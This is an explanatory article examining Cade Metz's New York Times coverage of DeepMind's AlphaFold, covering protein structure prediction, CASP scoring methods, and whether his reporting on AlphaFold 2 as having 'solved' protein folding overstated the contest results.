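# Cade Metz's reporting on DeepMind's AlphaFold and protein structure prediction

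## What is AlphaFold, and how did Metz come to report on it?

AlphaFold is a computer system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the order of its amino acids, the small molecules that make it up. DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, entered the first version in a scientific contest in 2018 and won. AlphaFold 2 followed in 2020 and was far more accurate. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in 2024.

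Cade Metz has reported on the system for The New York Times since that first win. Metz, a technology correspondent, covers subjects including artificial intelligence, driverless cars and robotics, and previously worked at Wired and The Register, a British technology news site, according to the Computer History Museum's *Cade Metz* profile. He also wrote the book *Genius Makers*.

### Proteins and their shapes

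A protein is a chain of amino acids, often hundreds long, that folds into a particular shape. Biologists call each link a residue. The shape largely determines what the protein does. For example, the virus that causes covid-19 attaches to human cells because the spike protein on its surface fits proteins on theirs. Shape also matters to drug designers because many drugs work by fitting into a protein. Chemists often use simulations to look for a good fit, which requires the protein's structure. In 2020 they had that structure for only about a quarter of the roughly 20,000 human proteins, according to MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology*, which cites Janet Thornton of the European Bioinformatics Institute.

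Measuring a single protein structure in the laboratory can take years of trial and error and hundreds of thousands of dollars. In X-ray crystallography, researchers crystallise the protein and infer its structure from how the crystal scatters X-rays. Nuclear magnetic resonance gives distances between atoms from their behaviour in a strong magnetic field, and cryo-electron microscopy builds a picture from many images of frozen molecules. Reading a protein's sequence is cheap by comparison. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), which announced the system's second version, reported 180 million known sequences and about 170,000 measured structures.

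The hope of closing that gap by computer goes back to the biochemist Christian Anfinsen, whose experiments around 1961 showed that a protein's sequence encodes its folded structure, with some exceptions. In principle, then, a computer could predict the structure from the sequence alone, but not by trying every possible shape. Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in the late 1960s that a chain searching at random would need longer than the age of the universe to find its proper form, while most small proteins fold within milliseconds to seconds.

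People use the phrase "protein folding problem" for two different questions. The first, protein structure prediction, is what final shape a protein takes, given its sequence. The second, the physics of folding, is how the chain gets there, including which forces pull it, what route it takes, and why it folds so fast. AlphaFold addresses the first question. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, argue that a program that predicts shapes well does not thereby explain folding. They liken it to a powerful new experimental technique for determining structures. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, point out that a single predicted shape also leaves out a good deal of biology, because proteins move and often change form when they bind to something.

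### How the contest works

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress in predicting protein structures, but some of their successes may have involved proteins whose structures they already knew. To rule this out, John Moult of the University of Maryland and other scientists set up the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, in 1994. Every two years the organisers collect the sequences of about 100 proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved but not published, or are about to solve. Teams typically get three weeks to send back a prediction. Assessors, who know each team only by a number, then compare the predictions with the measured structures. The hardest targets, in a category called free modelling, have no detectable relative of known structure to use as a template.

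Early results were poor. The New York Times headlined its 1997 report on the second round "Proteins 1, Computer 0", and Lupas and colleagues recall an assessor joking at the time that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". Some gains followed, but then there was hardly any progress for roughly a decade.

CASP's main score is the Global Distance Test, or GDT. Software lays the predicted structure over the measured one as closely as it can, using one carbon atom in each residue to mark that residue's position. It then works out what percentage of residues lie within 1 ångström (Å) of their measured positions, an ångström being a ten-billionth of a metre and roughly the scale of an atom. It does the same for 2, 4 and 8 Å, and averages the four percentages:

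GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If 70 per cent of the residues in a prediction lie within 1 Å, 90 per cent within 2 Å, 98 per cent within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is (70 + 90 + 98 + 100) / 4, or 89.5. A residue that is 3 Å out counts towards two of the four percentages. A residue more than 8 Å out counts towards none, however far out it is.

Lupas and colleagues write that, very roughly, a score near 20 means a largely random model, 50 means the overall arrangement of the chain is right, and above 80 the details are increasingly right too. The score at which a prediction is as good as an experiment is less settled. Moult has informally put it at about 90, while Lupas and colleagues and Bouatta and colleagues both put it above 95.

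The other common measure is root-mean-square deviation, or RMSD, a kind of average distance between predicted and measured atoms. It is calculated by squaring each atom's error, averaging the squares and taking the square root, so large errors count heavily. If 95 of a protein's 100 residues are 1 Å out and the other five, in a loose tail, are 20 Å out, the average of the squares is 20.95 and the RMSD is about 4.6 Å. That looks like a bad prediction, even though almost all of the protein is in the right place. The same model has a GDT of 95. DeepMind's scientists often report a version of RMSD that leaves out the worst-fitting 5 per cent of residues, which would be 1 Å in this example. Leaving them out protects the figure against flaws in the measured structure, but it can also hide real mistakes in the prediction.

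### From a sequence to a structure

Both early versions of AlphaFold draw on evolutionary data. Related organisms carry slightly different copies of the same protein. If mutations at two positions tend to occur together, the residues (amino acids) at those positions probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to be offset by a change in the other for the protein to keep working. Academic groups had used this pattern for years before DeepMind entered the field. *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*, by Senior, Evans and colleagues, describes the 2018 system. It used a neural network, a program that engineers tune on examples instead of writing out its rules, to predict distances between pairs of residues. A separate procedure then adjusted the chain to fit those predictions as closely as it could.

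DeepMind replaced this design for 2020. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a single network that predicts the coordinates of the atoms directly.

The software first searches very large databases for relatives of the sequence and lines them up in rows, so that each column holds the matching residue from every relative. If laboratories have already measured the structures of some relatives, it also uses a few of those structures as input.

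The network then works on two tables. One is the alignment of related sequences. The other has an entry for each pair of residues in the protein, which stores what the network has computed so far about their relative positions. A stack of 48 processing blocks, which DeepMind named the Evoformer, repeatedly updates both tables. Patterns of joint mutation in the alignment change the pair entries, and the pair entries affect which parts of the alignment carry the most weight. If residue A is close to B, and B is close to C, then A and C cannot be far apart, so the network also updates each pair's entry using the entries that link its two residues to a third.

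A second part of the network, the structure module, turns the tables into positions in space. It treats each residue as a small rigid piece that can move independently of its neighbours. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module repeatedly shifts and turns them until they form the backbone of the protein. It also calculates the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone. Because the chain can come apart during this process, the module can correct one stretch without moving the rest of the protein.

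The network then takes its output back in as input and repeats the whole calculation, which DeepMind calls recycling. To see how the answer develops, Jumper and colleagues extracted 192 intermediate structures, one for each of the 48 blocks in each of four passes. The network found the final structure of the protein LmrP within the first few layers, but it kept rearranging segments of ORF8, a small coronavirus protein, almost to the end. Nothing in the method requires these intermediate structures to resemble the stages a real protein chain passes through as it folds.

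AlphaFold finishes by tidying the chemical bonds, which makes no difference to accuracy, and giving each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100. The score comes from a small extra network, trained to estimate how well the predicted distances around a residue would agree with the measured ones. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains that DeepMind divides the scores into four bands, from very high (90 and above) to very low. In a test on 10,795 protein chains, the score had a correlation of 0.76 with actual accuracy, so it is a useful guide but not a guarantee.

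AlphaFold depends on earlier laboratory work. DeepMind trained the network on structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, and then trained it again on those structures plus the network's own more confident predictions for about 350,000 other sequences. Jumper and colleagues report that accuracy drops substantially when the search finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, and that the system does much worse on proteins whose shape depends mostly on contact with other, different chains.

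### The 2018 win and the article of February 2019

Metz first reported on the older, weaker version of AlphaFold. At CASP13, in 2018, it beat the other teams by an unusual margin on the hardest targets. *Before and after AlphaFold2* gives it a total of 52.8 there, against 36.6 for the runner-up, on a scale that reflects how far each team's models were above the average. It did less well when compared with the measured structures, with a median GDT of 68.5 over all targets and 58.9 on the hardest, where the best median two years before had been about 40. It supplied the best model for only about a third of the targets, and Lupas and colleagues judge the performance "more incremental than transformational".

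Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist then at Harvard Medical School, had entered a system of his own. Afterward he wrote a long blog post, *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, in which he called DeepMind's advance roughly "two CASPs in one", meaning about twice the progress that recent rounds had led people to expect. He said the problem was not solved. He thought predictions of proteins' overall shapes might become accurate in another four years if the trend held, but saw no real reason to assume it would. He also doubted that an academic group would have received the same coverage, since a gain of about the same size in the previous round had received almost none.

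Metz's article, "Making New Drugs With a Dose of Artificial Intelligence", appeared in The New York Times on 5 February 2019 and described the result through the scientist AlQuraishi. "I was surprised and deflated," AlQuraishi told Metz, in a passage reprinted by the blog *Research different*. "They were way out in front of everyone else." Metz presented the result as a contest that academics had lost to a laboratory under Google's parent company. He also made clear that much work remained. "No one knows how to solve the problem," he wrote of the protein folding problem, in lines quoted in MDedge's *Quick Byte*, and even the winners "only chip away at it". That agrees with what AlQuraishi had written two months earlier. Metz used "protein folding problem" to mean predicting proteins' shapes, the narrower of the term's two meanings and the one CASP tests.

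Metz then turned from the contest to medicine, writing that a solution could streamline how scientists create new drugs and fight disease. He described deep learning, the kind of AI DeepMind specialises in, as "rapidly changing drug discovery science", and reported that a growing number of companies were applying similar methods to other parts of the long process of making a medicine. He also quoted Derek Lowe, a drug discovery researcher in industry who writes the blog *In the Pipeline*. Lowe did not expect machines to replace chemists, but said that "the chemists who use machines will replace those that don't".

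This link to drugs had less evidence behind it than the account of the contest did. Lowe's remark is about machines in chemistry generally rather than AlphaFold. The CASP13 scores measured how well the whole chain matched, and AlQuraishi explains in his post why that is a poor guide to practical use. Biologists often want to know how the atoms sit at one site, such as the pocket where a protein does its chemical work, and a good overall score can conceal errors there. The 2018 system's median GDT was also below 70, well short of the accuracy at which such details become dependable. It was reasonable to hope for medical benefits, and Metz wrote only that they "could" follow, but the contest had not tested this.

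In Lifeboat Foundation's *Making New Drugs With a Dose of Artificial Intelligence*, Metz wrote that universities and big drug companies were unlikely to match resources like DeepMind's, although cloud services were lowering the price of computing power and AlQuraishi was urging the life sciences to pay more attention to this kind of AI. AlQuraishi's post was somewhat more hopeful for academics. He guessed that about half of AlphaFold's gain came from simple ideas, which others could copy quickly, and half from sophisticated engineering. Others did copy the ideas. By the 2020 contest, more than half of the entries used some form of deep learning, and the biologist David Baker's team at the University of Washington had built ideas from the 2018 AlphaFold into its own program. Baker told MIT Technology Review that it still came a "very distant second" to DeepMind.

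## What did the November 2020 article say, and whom did it quote?

Metz's report on AlphaFold 2, "London A.I. Lab Claims Breakthrough That Could Accelerate Drug Discovery", appeared in The New York Times (2020) on 30 November, the day the CASP14 results became public. Reporters had some advance notice. MIT Technology Review mentions a press conference the week before, and the contest organisers' press release, CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), was embargoed until 15.30 GMT that Monday.

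Metz began with the biologists who spend months, years or even decades trying to determine the shape of a single protein, sometimes without ever succeeding. He wrote that DeepMind's system could do this in a few hours, perhaps a few minutes. In its announcement that day, DeepMind wrote of "a matter of days".

### "Claims" and "solved"

The word "claims" in the headline leaves open whether DeepMind was right. Metz also attributed the claim at first, writing that DeepMind "said Monday" that AlphaFold had solved the protein folding problem, by which he again meant structure prediction. Three paragraphs later he wrote in his own voice that DeepMind "solved the problem with a wide range of proteins", reaching an accuracy that rivalled physical experiments. He did not say it had solved the problem for all proteins. The headline may be more cautious than the article because newspaper editors usually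 write the headlines.

In Metz's article, only Metz and DeepMind call the problem solved, although the CASP organisers, who ran the contest, had said much the same with qualifications. DeepMind said in its announcement that the organisers had recognised AlphaFold as a solution, and the organisers used the word "solution" in the title of their own release. One of them, Andriy Kryshtafovych, said in the release that the problem "has been largely solved for single proteins". John Moult, who chairs CASP, told the journal Nature that "in some sense the problem is solved", in a report that Scientific American also ran as *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*. Metz included neither Kryshtafovych's remark nor Moult's.

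The Star Tribune, a Minneapolis newspaper, ran a shortened version that kept the sentence attributing "solved" to DeepMind but cut the one in which Metz makes the claim himself. It also ends with a warning that the technology would affect only a small part of drug development. In the full article, that warning comes less than halfway through.

### Moult and the contest results

Moult was the first scientist Metz quoted. His quote, "I always hoped I would live to see this day," comes directly after Metz's own statement that DeepMind had solved the problem. Metz explained Moult's role at CASP and wrote that Moult and the other organisers had reviewed DeepMind's results. Moult was therefore well placed to judge them, and he did not work for DeepMind, but he was hardly a detached observer because he had worked on the problem for much of his career.

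In a later, more informative comment, he said that most atoms in the predictions were within an atom's width of their measured positions, and that where they were not, there were "other possible explanations of the differences". According to CASP's release, these are errors in the experiment and other shapes that the protein can also take. The Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, a doctoral student's account of the conference that week, describes an example of experimental error that the organisers gave there. Osnat Herzberg's group compared AlphaFold's model of a viral protein with its own measured structure, found that the two disagreed about one amino acid, and realised that the group itself had made the mistake.

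In one of the article's firmest cautions, Metz reported that the system predicts a protein's shape accurately "about two-thirds of the time". This figure is the share of CASP14 targets on which AlphaFold scored above 90 on the GDT scale. According to CASP's release, accuracy on most of the other targets was also high, though not quite at the level of an experiment. Metz did not mention the threshold, so a reader could easily take the other third for failures and think AlphaFold somewhat worse than it was.

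### Lupas and the half-hour solution

Metz's main example of AlphaFold in use came from Andrei Lupas, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology in Germany. His team had spent a decade trying to find the shape of a protein from an archaeon, a single-celled organism resembling a bacterium. The protein spans the cell's membrane, which makes it hard to study in the laboratory. Metz wrote that with AlphaFold, Lupas "cracked the problem in half an hour."

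The half hour was the last step of a longer job. Lupas's team had already crystallised the protein and recorded how it scattered X-rays. A detector measures the strength of each scattered beam but not its phase, which is how far its waves are out of step with those of the other beams. Researchers need both to calculate the structure, and molecular replacement is one way to get the missing phases. They take a model they expect to resemble the protein, use a computer to find how it would sit in the crystal, and use the phases it would produce. The method works only if the model is close to the real structure, and for almost ten years Lupas had none close enough.

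Lupas got a model of his protein because the contest's assessors suspected cheating. They knew DeepMind's team only as group 427, and its predictions were remarkably good. At an online meeting in August 2020, one assessor, Nick Grishin, said the group was either close to solving the folding problem "or they cheated somehow". Lupas and colleagues recount that they then offered their own protein as a test, since its structure was still unsolved and nobody could have looked it up. Group 427's model scored about 80 on the GDT scale, against about 55 for the next best teams, and Lupas and colleagues readily solved the structure with it.

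Metz mentioned neither the X-ray data nor the suspicion of cheating. Without the data, the story reads as if AlphaFold had replaced the experiment, when in fact it had helped a stalled experiment succeed. The full account is arguably better evidence for AlphaFold, since the measurements checked the prediction. It also shows that a model can be very useful without reaching a score of 90, the threshold behind Metz's two-thirds figure.

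Lupas was also an assessor at CASP14, so he was judging AlphaFold as well as benefiting from it. DeepMind and Nature both mentioned this, while Metz introduced him only as someone who had "worked with AlphaFold". The scoring was meant to be blind, but Lupas told Nature that he, like most people, had guessed who group 427 was. His enthusiasm was real and well informed, but readers would have wanted to know about both roles.

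### The pandemic, Baker and Marconi

The article came out in the first year of covid-19, and Metz devoted much of its second half to pandemics. He wrote that AlphaFold had arrived too late to make a significant difference to this one. For the next one, Lupas suggested testing every drug already licensed for human use to see whether it worked against the new virus. Predicted shapes for the virus's proteins would help researchers narrow the search, and licensed drugs have already been through safety trials. "We could face the next pandemic with the drugs we already have," he said.

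As an example of an old drug put to new use, Metz cited baricitinib, a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. BenevolentAI, another London company, had identified it early in 2020 as a possible treatment for covid-19, which Metz had reported that April. BenevolentAI's software searched the scientific literature for existing medicines that might work, according to The Next Web's *Drug discovery might be the best use of AI to tackle the pandemic* (2020). Metz called it "a simpler form of artificial intelligence" than AlphaFold. The example supports the idea that AI can help find new uses for drugs, but it doesn't show that predicted protein shapes would help.

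Metz added that researchers had finished a clinical trial of baricitinib but had not yet released the results. This was out of date, because the US National Institutes of Health had announced the main results in September, according to its *Baricitinib plus remdesivir shows promise for treating COVID-19* (2020). Only the full paper was still unpublished, and it appeared on 11 December. Among 1,033 hospital patients, adding baricitinib to the antiviral drug remdesivir cut the median recovery time from eight days to seven. The US Food and Drug Administration had authorised the combination for emergency use on 19 November, according to its *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* (2020).

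Metz left out a more direct link between AlphaFold and the coronavirus. Earlier in 2020, DeepMind had published predicted structures for several of the virus's proteins. Its prediction for one of them, ORF3a, was very similar to the structure that Stephen Brohawn's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, released in June. This example would have shown readers what AlphaFold itself could do with a new virus, although it had not led to a treatment.

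David Baker, the third outside scientist, directs the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington. Metz described him as using similar technology to design drugs against the coronavirus. Baker said that "in several months" his group had designed proteins that neutralise the virus, and that it wanted to do such work in a couple of weeks. Metz reported his view that DeepMind's methods could help. Metz did not mention that Baker's team came second at CASP14, with a summed score of 92.1 to AlphaFold's 244.0, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. That result would have given Baker's words more weight, because a losing competitor has less reason than most to praise the winner.

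The last outside source Metz quoted, Vincent Marconi of Emory University in Atlanta, had no connection with AlphaFold. Metz wrote that he "helped lead" the baricitinib trial. Emory University's *Baricitinib speeds COVID-19 recovery in NIAID trial* (2020) describes him as a co-investigator whose leading role was in giving the drug to patients earlier in the pandemic, before the trial. Marconi said that any new medicine must still go through large clinical trials, which "takes time."

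Metz then wrote, without naming a source, that DeepMind's methods could in some cases be used to find out whether a trial will fail because of toxic reactions or other problems. This is among the boldest medical claims in the article. The CASP results are not evidence for or against it, because the contest tested predicted shapes, and a drug can be toxic for many reasons that a protein's shape does not reveal.

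### DeepMind's plans, and the remark about games

Metz quoted or paraphrased three people at DeepMind, including Kathryn Tunyasuvunakool, a research scientist, and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive and co-founder. In Metz's paraphrase, Tunyasuvunakool described the system as a "powerful, if imperfect" solution. Hassabis said that DeepMind planned to publish details of its work, though probably not until the following year, and was exploring ways to share the technology. Metz noted that DeepMind does not sell products directly to other laboratories, and suggested that it might offer access over the internet.

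Other scientists cared a lot about this because they could not yet use or reproduce the system. The Oxford student, who had heard DeepMind's talk at the conference, thought there was far too little information to build anything similar.

The article ends with DeepMind's history in games. Its systems had beaten people at the board game Go and the video game StarCraft, which Metz called "enormously technical achievements with no practical application". But Hassabis had always described the games as stepping stones towards AI that helps people understand the world, as MIT Technology Review reported the same day. The last quote is from John Jumper, who leads the AlphaFold team: "We don't want to be a leader board company. We want real biological relevance." Jumper was describing a goal, and Lupas's protein was the only example in the article of AlphaFold having already helped a biologist.

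### The cautions, and who voiced them

Metz included a fair number of cautions, spread through the article:

| Caution | Who voices it |
| --- | --- |
| The methods need refining before they can speed up drug development | Moult and other, unnamed researchers |
| AlphaFold comes too late to make much difference to covid-19 | Metz |
| It would affect only a small part of finding medicines and analysing disease | Unnamed "experts" |
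| It is unclear when or how DeepMind will share the technology | Metz; Hassabis confirms that the plans are unsettled |
| The solution is "powerful, if imperfect" | Tunyasuvunakool, of DeepMind |
| Predictions are accurate about two-thirds of the time | Metz, from the CASP results |
| Clinical trials take time | Marconi |

The caution about medicine is the broadest, and it matters most because the headline promises faster drug discovery. It would have been more convincing if the article had named the experts, because readers could not tell who they were or what they knew about making drugs. The Oxford student also warned that protein structure is only one factor in drug development, and referred readers to Derek Lowe, the drug researcher Metz had quoted in 2019.

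None of the four outside scientists Metz named disputes the word "solved", and the only named person who calls the solution imperfect worked for DeepMind. His choice of sources may partly explain this, since two of the four had helped run or judge the contest and a third hoped to use the technology. But specialists quoted elsewhere that day were hardly more sceptical. Mohammed AlQuraishi, the rival whose dismay had featured in Metz's 2019 article, told Nature that the core problem "has arguably been solved".

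The reservations scientists expressed were mostly about what the result covered. Moult noted in Nature that AlphaFold was weak on proteins whose shape depends on their neighbours. DeepMind wrote that there was still much to learn about how proteins interact with DNA and small molecules, which include most drugs. Metz mentioned neither limit. He wrote that scientists who can predict a protein's shape "can determine how other molecules will bind" to it. That is a separate problem, and CASP14 had not shown that AlphaFold could solve it.

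## Did the article overstate the result?

The contest results support most of what Metz wrote about AlphaFold's accuracy, though some of his wording was loose. He is more open to criticism for using the word "solved" and for leaving out AlphaFold's limits, above all that predicting a protein's shape does not explain how it folds.

### "About two-thirds of the time"

AlphaFold's median GDT at CASP14 was 92.4 over all targets and 87.0 on the hardest ones. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) divides the targets into 92 domains, which are compact parts of a protein that fold more or less independently. Counting the best of the five attempts that CASP allows, AlphaFold scored above 90 on 58 domains, or 63 per cent, which is the share Metz describes as "about two-thirds". It scored between 70 and 90 on another 29 and below 70 on only five.

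Even those five were not all plain failures. Mohammed AlQuraishi wrote in his December 2020 blog post *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that two were structures measured by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) and three were parts of larger complexes. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the organisers' account of the contest (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), reports that one of the NMR proteins moves between several shapes. For the other, the best predictions fitted the NMR data better than the experimenters' structure did. One of the proteins from a complex comes from the flagellum, the tail that some bacteria swim with. The complex contains 52 copies of the protein, each with a piece tucked into its neighbour, and the organisers had not told the teams how the copies fit together.

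"Two-thirds of the time" also sounds like the odds for any protein a biologist might try, but the contest could not establish those odds. The targets were single proteins, or parts of them, that laboratories had managed to measure. AlQuraishi thought they were harder than most measured proteins. But the doctoral student who wrote the Oxford Protein Informatics Group post warned that AlphaFold had learned from an archive with too many proteins that crystallise easily, so it might do worse on others.

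DeepMind later ran a broader test on 3,144 newly measured protein chains. In their 2021 Nature paper, Jumper and colleagues reported a median backbone error of 1.46 Å, compared with 0.96 Å at CASP14, with both figures leaving out the worst-fitting 5 per cent of residues. Some of that gap arises because the broader test scored whole chains instead of separate domains. AlphaFold was less accurate outside the contest, but not drastically so.

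### "Smaller than the width of an atom"

Metz wrote that AlphaFold's mistakes "with these proteins", meaning the two-thirds it predicted successfully, were smaller than the width of an atom. This is roughly right for targets that scored above 90, because Kryshtafovych and colleagues equate a score of 90 with an RMSD of about 1.5 Å, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. It would be wrong for the targets as a whole. DeepMind reported an average error of about 1.6 Å across all of them and was slightly more careful, calling it "comparable to the width of an atom".

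The 1.6 Å figure is the median RMSD for the backbone, using one carbon atom per residue, so it does not mean that every atom was that close to its measured position. When AlQuraishi included all the atoms, including those in side chains, the median rose to 2.1 Å, and a quarter of the predictions were off by 3 Å or more.

A model with a good overall score can also contain a bad stretch. AlphaFold's model of the coronavirus protein ORF8 scored 87, yet the Oxford student found a loop of about 30 residues clearly out of place. This may not have been AlphaFold's mistake, because the student added on 10 December that the loop looked much more like the prediction in a newer measured structure of ORF8.

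In the same post, the student used data from the CASP website to calculate a mean RMSD of 3.8 Å, which seems to contradict DeepMind's figure. The student found that 36 per cent of predictions were under 2 Å and 86 per cent were under 5 Å. Part of the explanation is that a few very bad predictions raise a mean much more than a median. If nine models are 1.5 Å out and a tenth is 25 Å out, the median is 1.5 Å but the mean is 3.85 Å. RMSD increases this effect because it gives large errors so much weight.

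That cannot be the whole explanation, because if only 36 per cent of the predictions were under 2 Å, the student's median must also have been above 2 Å. The two calculations probably covered different things, although the post does not say which atoms the student used or whether the figures are for whole proteins or domains. The choice between whole proteins and domains matters because two perfectly predicted domains set at the wrong angle to each other give a large RMSD for the whole protein.

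The student had invited readers to compare these errors with the typical resolution of a measured structure, about 2.5 Å, but added on 8 December that this was "an apples to oranges comparison". Resolution describes the finest detail the experimental data can show. The error in the atoms' positions is usually much smaller, so the comparison made AlphaFold look better than it should have.

AlphaFold's accuracy is better judged against the variation between experiments. The day after the announcement, Randy Read, a crystallographer at Cambridge, wrote on a mailing list that even accurate repeat measurements of the same protein tend to differ by 0.4 to 0.8 Å (Read 2020, *alpha-Fold 2?*). He thought Moult had perhaps exaggerated slightly in calling AlphaFold "on par" with experiment, and that "nearly on par" was fairer. The same correction applies to Metz's statement that its accuracy "rivalled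 physical experiments". *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (2023) later found that about 7 per cent of the predicted side chains it examined were clearly incompatible with the experimental data.

Metz's claim that AlphaFold worked in hours or even minutes went further than DeepMind's own, but it has held up fairly well. Jumper and colleagues report that the team had its predictions within a day, and usually much faster. A few targets needed extra work by hand. For one protein of 2,180 residues, the researchers predicted pieces separately and used them to guide a prediction of the whole.

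### The dispute over "solved"

Stephen Curry, a structural biologist, argued against the word "solved" in a post on the blogging site Occam's Typewriter on 2 December 2020. He was responding to "breathless reporting in the media" in general and did not mention Metz. He called AlphaFold 2 a big step forward but gave several reasons for thinking the problem remained open.

One critic objected that a third of the predictions fell short of experimental accuracy, and that nobody knew which third until the assessors compared them with the measured structures. "Would you buy a satnav that was only 67% accurate?" he asked. On 12 December he withdrew the comparison, explaining that GDT scores are graded and broadly reflect how close each prediction is, so a model that scores below 90 may still be good.

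This does not fully answer his complaint, because a biologist with a new protein has no measured structure to check the prediction against. AlphaFold's confidence score is a better answer. Kryshtafovych and colleagues rated the accuracy of AlphaFold's estimates of its own errors at CASP14 at an average of 0.91 out of 1. Metz did not mention the confidence score, which would have given readers a better idea of whether biologists could rely on the system than "two-thirds of the time" did.

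Curry also argued that AlphaFold was not ready for designing drugs, which requires atomic positions to within about 0.3 Å. AlphaFold's best prediction had an RMSD of 0.9 Å over all atoms. Curry could not tell from DeepMind's announcement whether the 1.6 Å figure covered all atoms or only the backbone. It covered only the backbone, which strengthens his argument.

Curry's standard of 0.3 Å was strict, though, since by Read's figures two measurements of the same protein usually differ by more than that. Curry told a commenter that the figure was an average for a typical high-resolution crystal structure, and that the error would be much larger in some surface loops. AlQuraishi thought many uses in biology needed only 3 or 4 Å, but he agreed with Curry that drug discovery needed greater accuracy. He expected little short-term change in drug discovery, in part because most of the cost comes at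 later stages. On the day of the announcement he had been more hopeful, telling MIT Technology Review that the result had "immediate relevance to pharmaceutical applications". Metz's headline, which promised faster drug discovery, therefore had some expert support at the time.

Curry also worried that a system trained on known structures would struggle with unfamiliar folds. The contest results were fairly good evidence against this. On the organisers' trend line, the best models scored about 95 on the easiest targets and still about 85 on the hardest.

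There was no such answer to his point about complexes, which are groups of proteins that work together. Examples include ribosomes, which build proteins, and ion channels, which let charged particles through cell membranes. Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that most proteins work in such groups, and that CASP14 brought only small progress in predicting them. The notes to CASP's press release said the score of 90 applied to "single proteins or domains, not protein complexes", but Metz did not report this.

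In a tweet quoted in Making Science Public's *Protein folding and science communication* (2020), the computational biologist Lior Pachter said he did not mind Google hyping its own impressive work, but he objected to biologists "who ought to know better" proclaiming that protein folding was solved. He told them to have "some self respect." If Pachter was right, a reporter who checked the claim with specialists could easily have picked up the same exaggeration from them.

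AlQuraishi was one of the specialists who used the word, and he defended it in detail. He pointed out that people use "protein folding" for at least five different tasks:

- predicting the shape of a single domain
- predicting the shape of a whole protein chain
- predicting the shape of a complex
- predicting the main alternative shapes of a protein
- predicting the route by which a chain folds

He claimed the problem was solved only for ordinary single chains, and only when the system has related sequences to work from. He judged that AlphaFold was right to within 3 or 4 Å for more than 90 per cent of those. That standard is much looser than a GDT of 90, which explains how Metz could write both that AlphaFold predicts shapes "reliably" and that it is accurate two-thirds of the time. Metz did not explain that the two statements depend on different standards.

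AlQuraishi distinguished scientific problems, where nobody knows whether a route to the answer exists, from engineering problems, where experts know what pieces they need even if assembling them takes enormous effort. AlphaFold 2 had shown that accurate prediction was possible, so he regarded complexes and most of the other gaps as engineering problems. He argued that if a method had to handle every odd case, nobody could ever call the problem solved. He accepted that "honest, thoughtful people can disagree", and partly wished that nobody had used the word "solved" at all.

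His definition is reasonable for single chains, but the argument about complexes was partly a forecast, because nobody had yet shown that the same approach would work on them. Newspaper readers who saw the word "solved" would not have had any of these conditions in mind. Metz's phrase "with a wide range of proteins" qualifies the claim, but it suggests that the exceptions are particular proteins, when whole kinds of question were still open.

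### Predicting a shape and explaining folding

The most important omission from Metz's article is the last task on AlQuraishi's list. Metz put "the protein folding problem" in quotation marks and immediately explained that AlphaFold predicts a shape from a string of amino acids, so a careful reader would have understood what the system did. But he didn't mention that scientists use the same name for the question of how a chain folds, or that this question was still open.

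Within days, the Oxford student wrote that AlphaFold 2 had solved structure prediction but not protein folding, which many press releases claimed it had solved. AlQuraishi agreed that the folding process was "a completely different problem" and said solving it might take five years or a hundred.

The distinction also matters for medicine, because proteins misfold in many diseases. Metz wrote that some researchers believed AlphaFold could help them understand genetic diseases "along the lines of Alzheimer's or cystic fibrosis", both of which involve misfolded proteins. Knowing a protein's normal shape may well help with such diseases, but it does not show why the protein sometimes misfolds.

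Some critics objected that AlphaFold was not a full solution because it relies on related sequences, whereas a real protein folds without using them. In their 2021 paper, the organisers, Kryshtafovych and colleagues, replied that accuracy on the hardest CASP14 targets did not fall when fewer related sequences were available. They acknowledged that DeepMind had found a drop in accuracy for proteins with very few known relatives, though even there some predictions were very good.

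Other critics thought a solution must include the folding process itself. The organisers traced this view to an old belief that a protein needs a specific built-in pathway, because it could never find its shape by random search. They called that argument fallacious. A chain becomes more stable as it folds, which steers it towards its final form, and researchers have designed many new proteins that fold correctly without designing a pathway for them.

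This is a good reason to think that a program can predict the final shape without following the route. It does not explain how any particular protein folds, and the organisers openly acknowledged how little anyone understood about what AlphaFold had learned. In three of the contest's proteins, AlphaFold correctly placed the parts that bind a zinc ion or a haem group, the iron-carrying unit in haemoglobin, although neither was included in the calculation. A physical simulation would need the zinc or haem to pull those parts into position. AlphaFold had learned what such sites look like, which is extremely useful for prediction but does not explain the forces involved.

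### How other outlets put it

Metz's article was not unusually bold compared with other coverage that day. In a Fortune feature, *Know when to fold ’em* (2020), Jeremy Kahn wrote that CASP had declared the folding problem solved, but he left out that the organisers had limited the claim to single proteins. Nature's news report, reprinted by Scientific American, attributed the word "solved" to Moult.

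| Source | How it describes the result | Complexes | Confidence score | Benefits for medicine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The New York Times | DeepMind "solved the problem with a wide range of proteins" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Could speed up drug development, but affects only a small part of it |
| CASP | "largely solved for single proteins" | Named as the next frontier | Not mentioned | Could "revolutionise" medical research |
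| MIT Technology Review | "has solved" a grand challenge, in the headline | Not mentioned | Mentioned | Could help researchers design drugs |
| Kahn | CASP declared the problem solved | Interactions named as the next challenge | Explained | Could save years and hundreds of millions of dollars |
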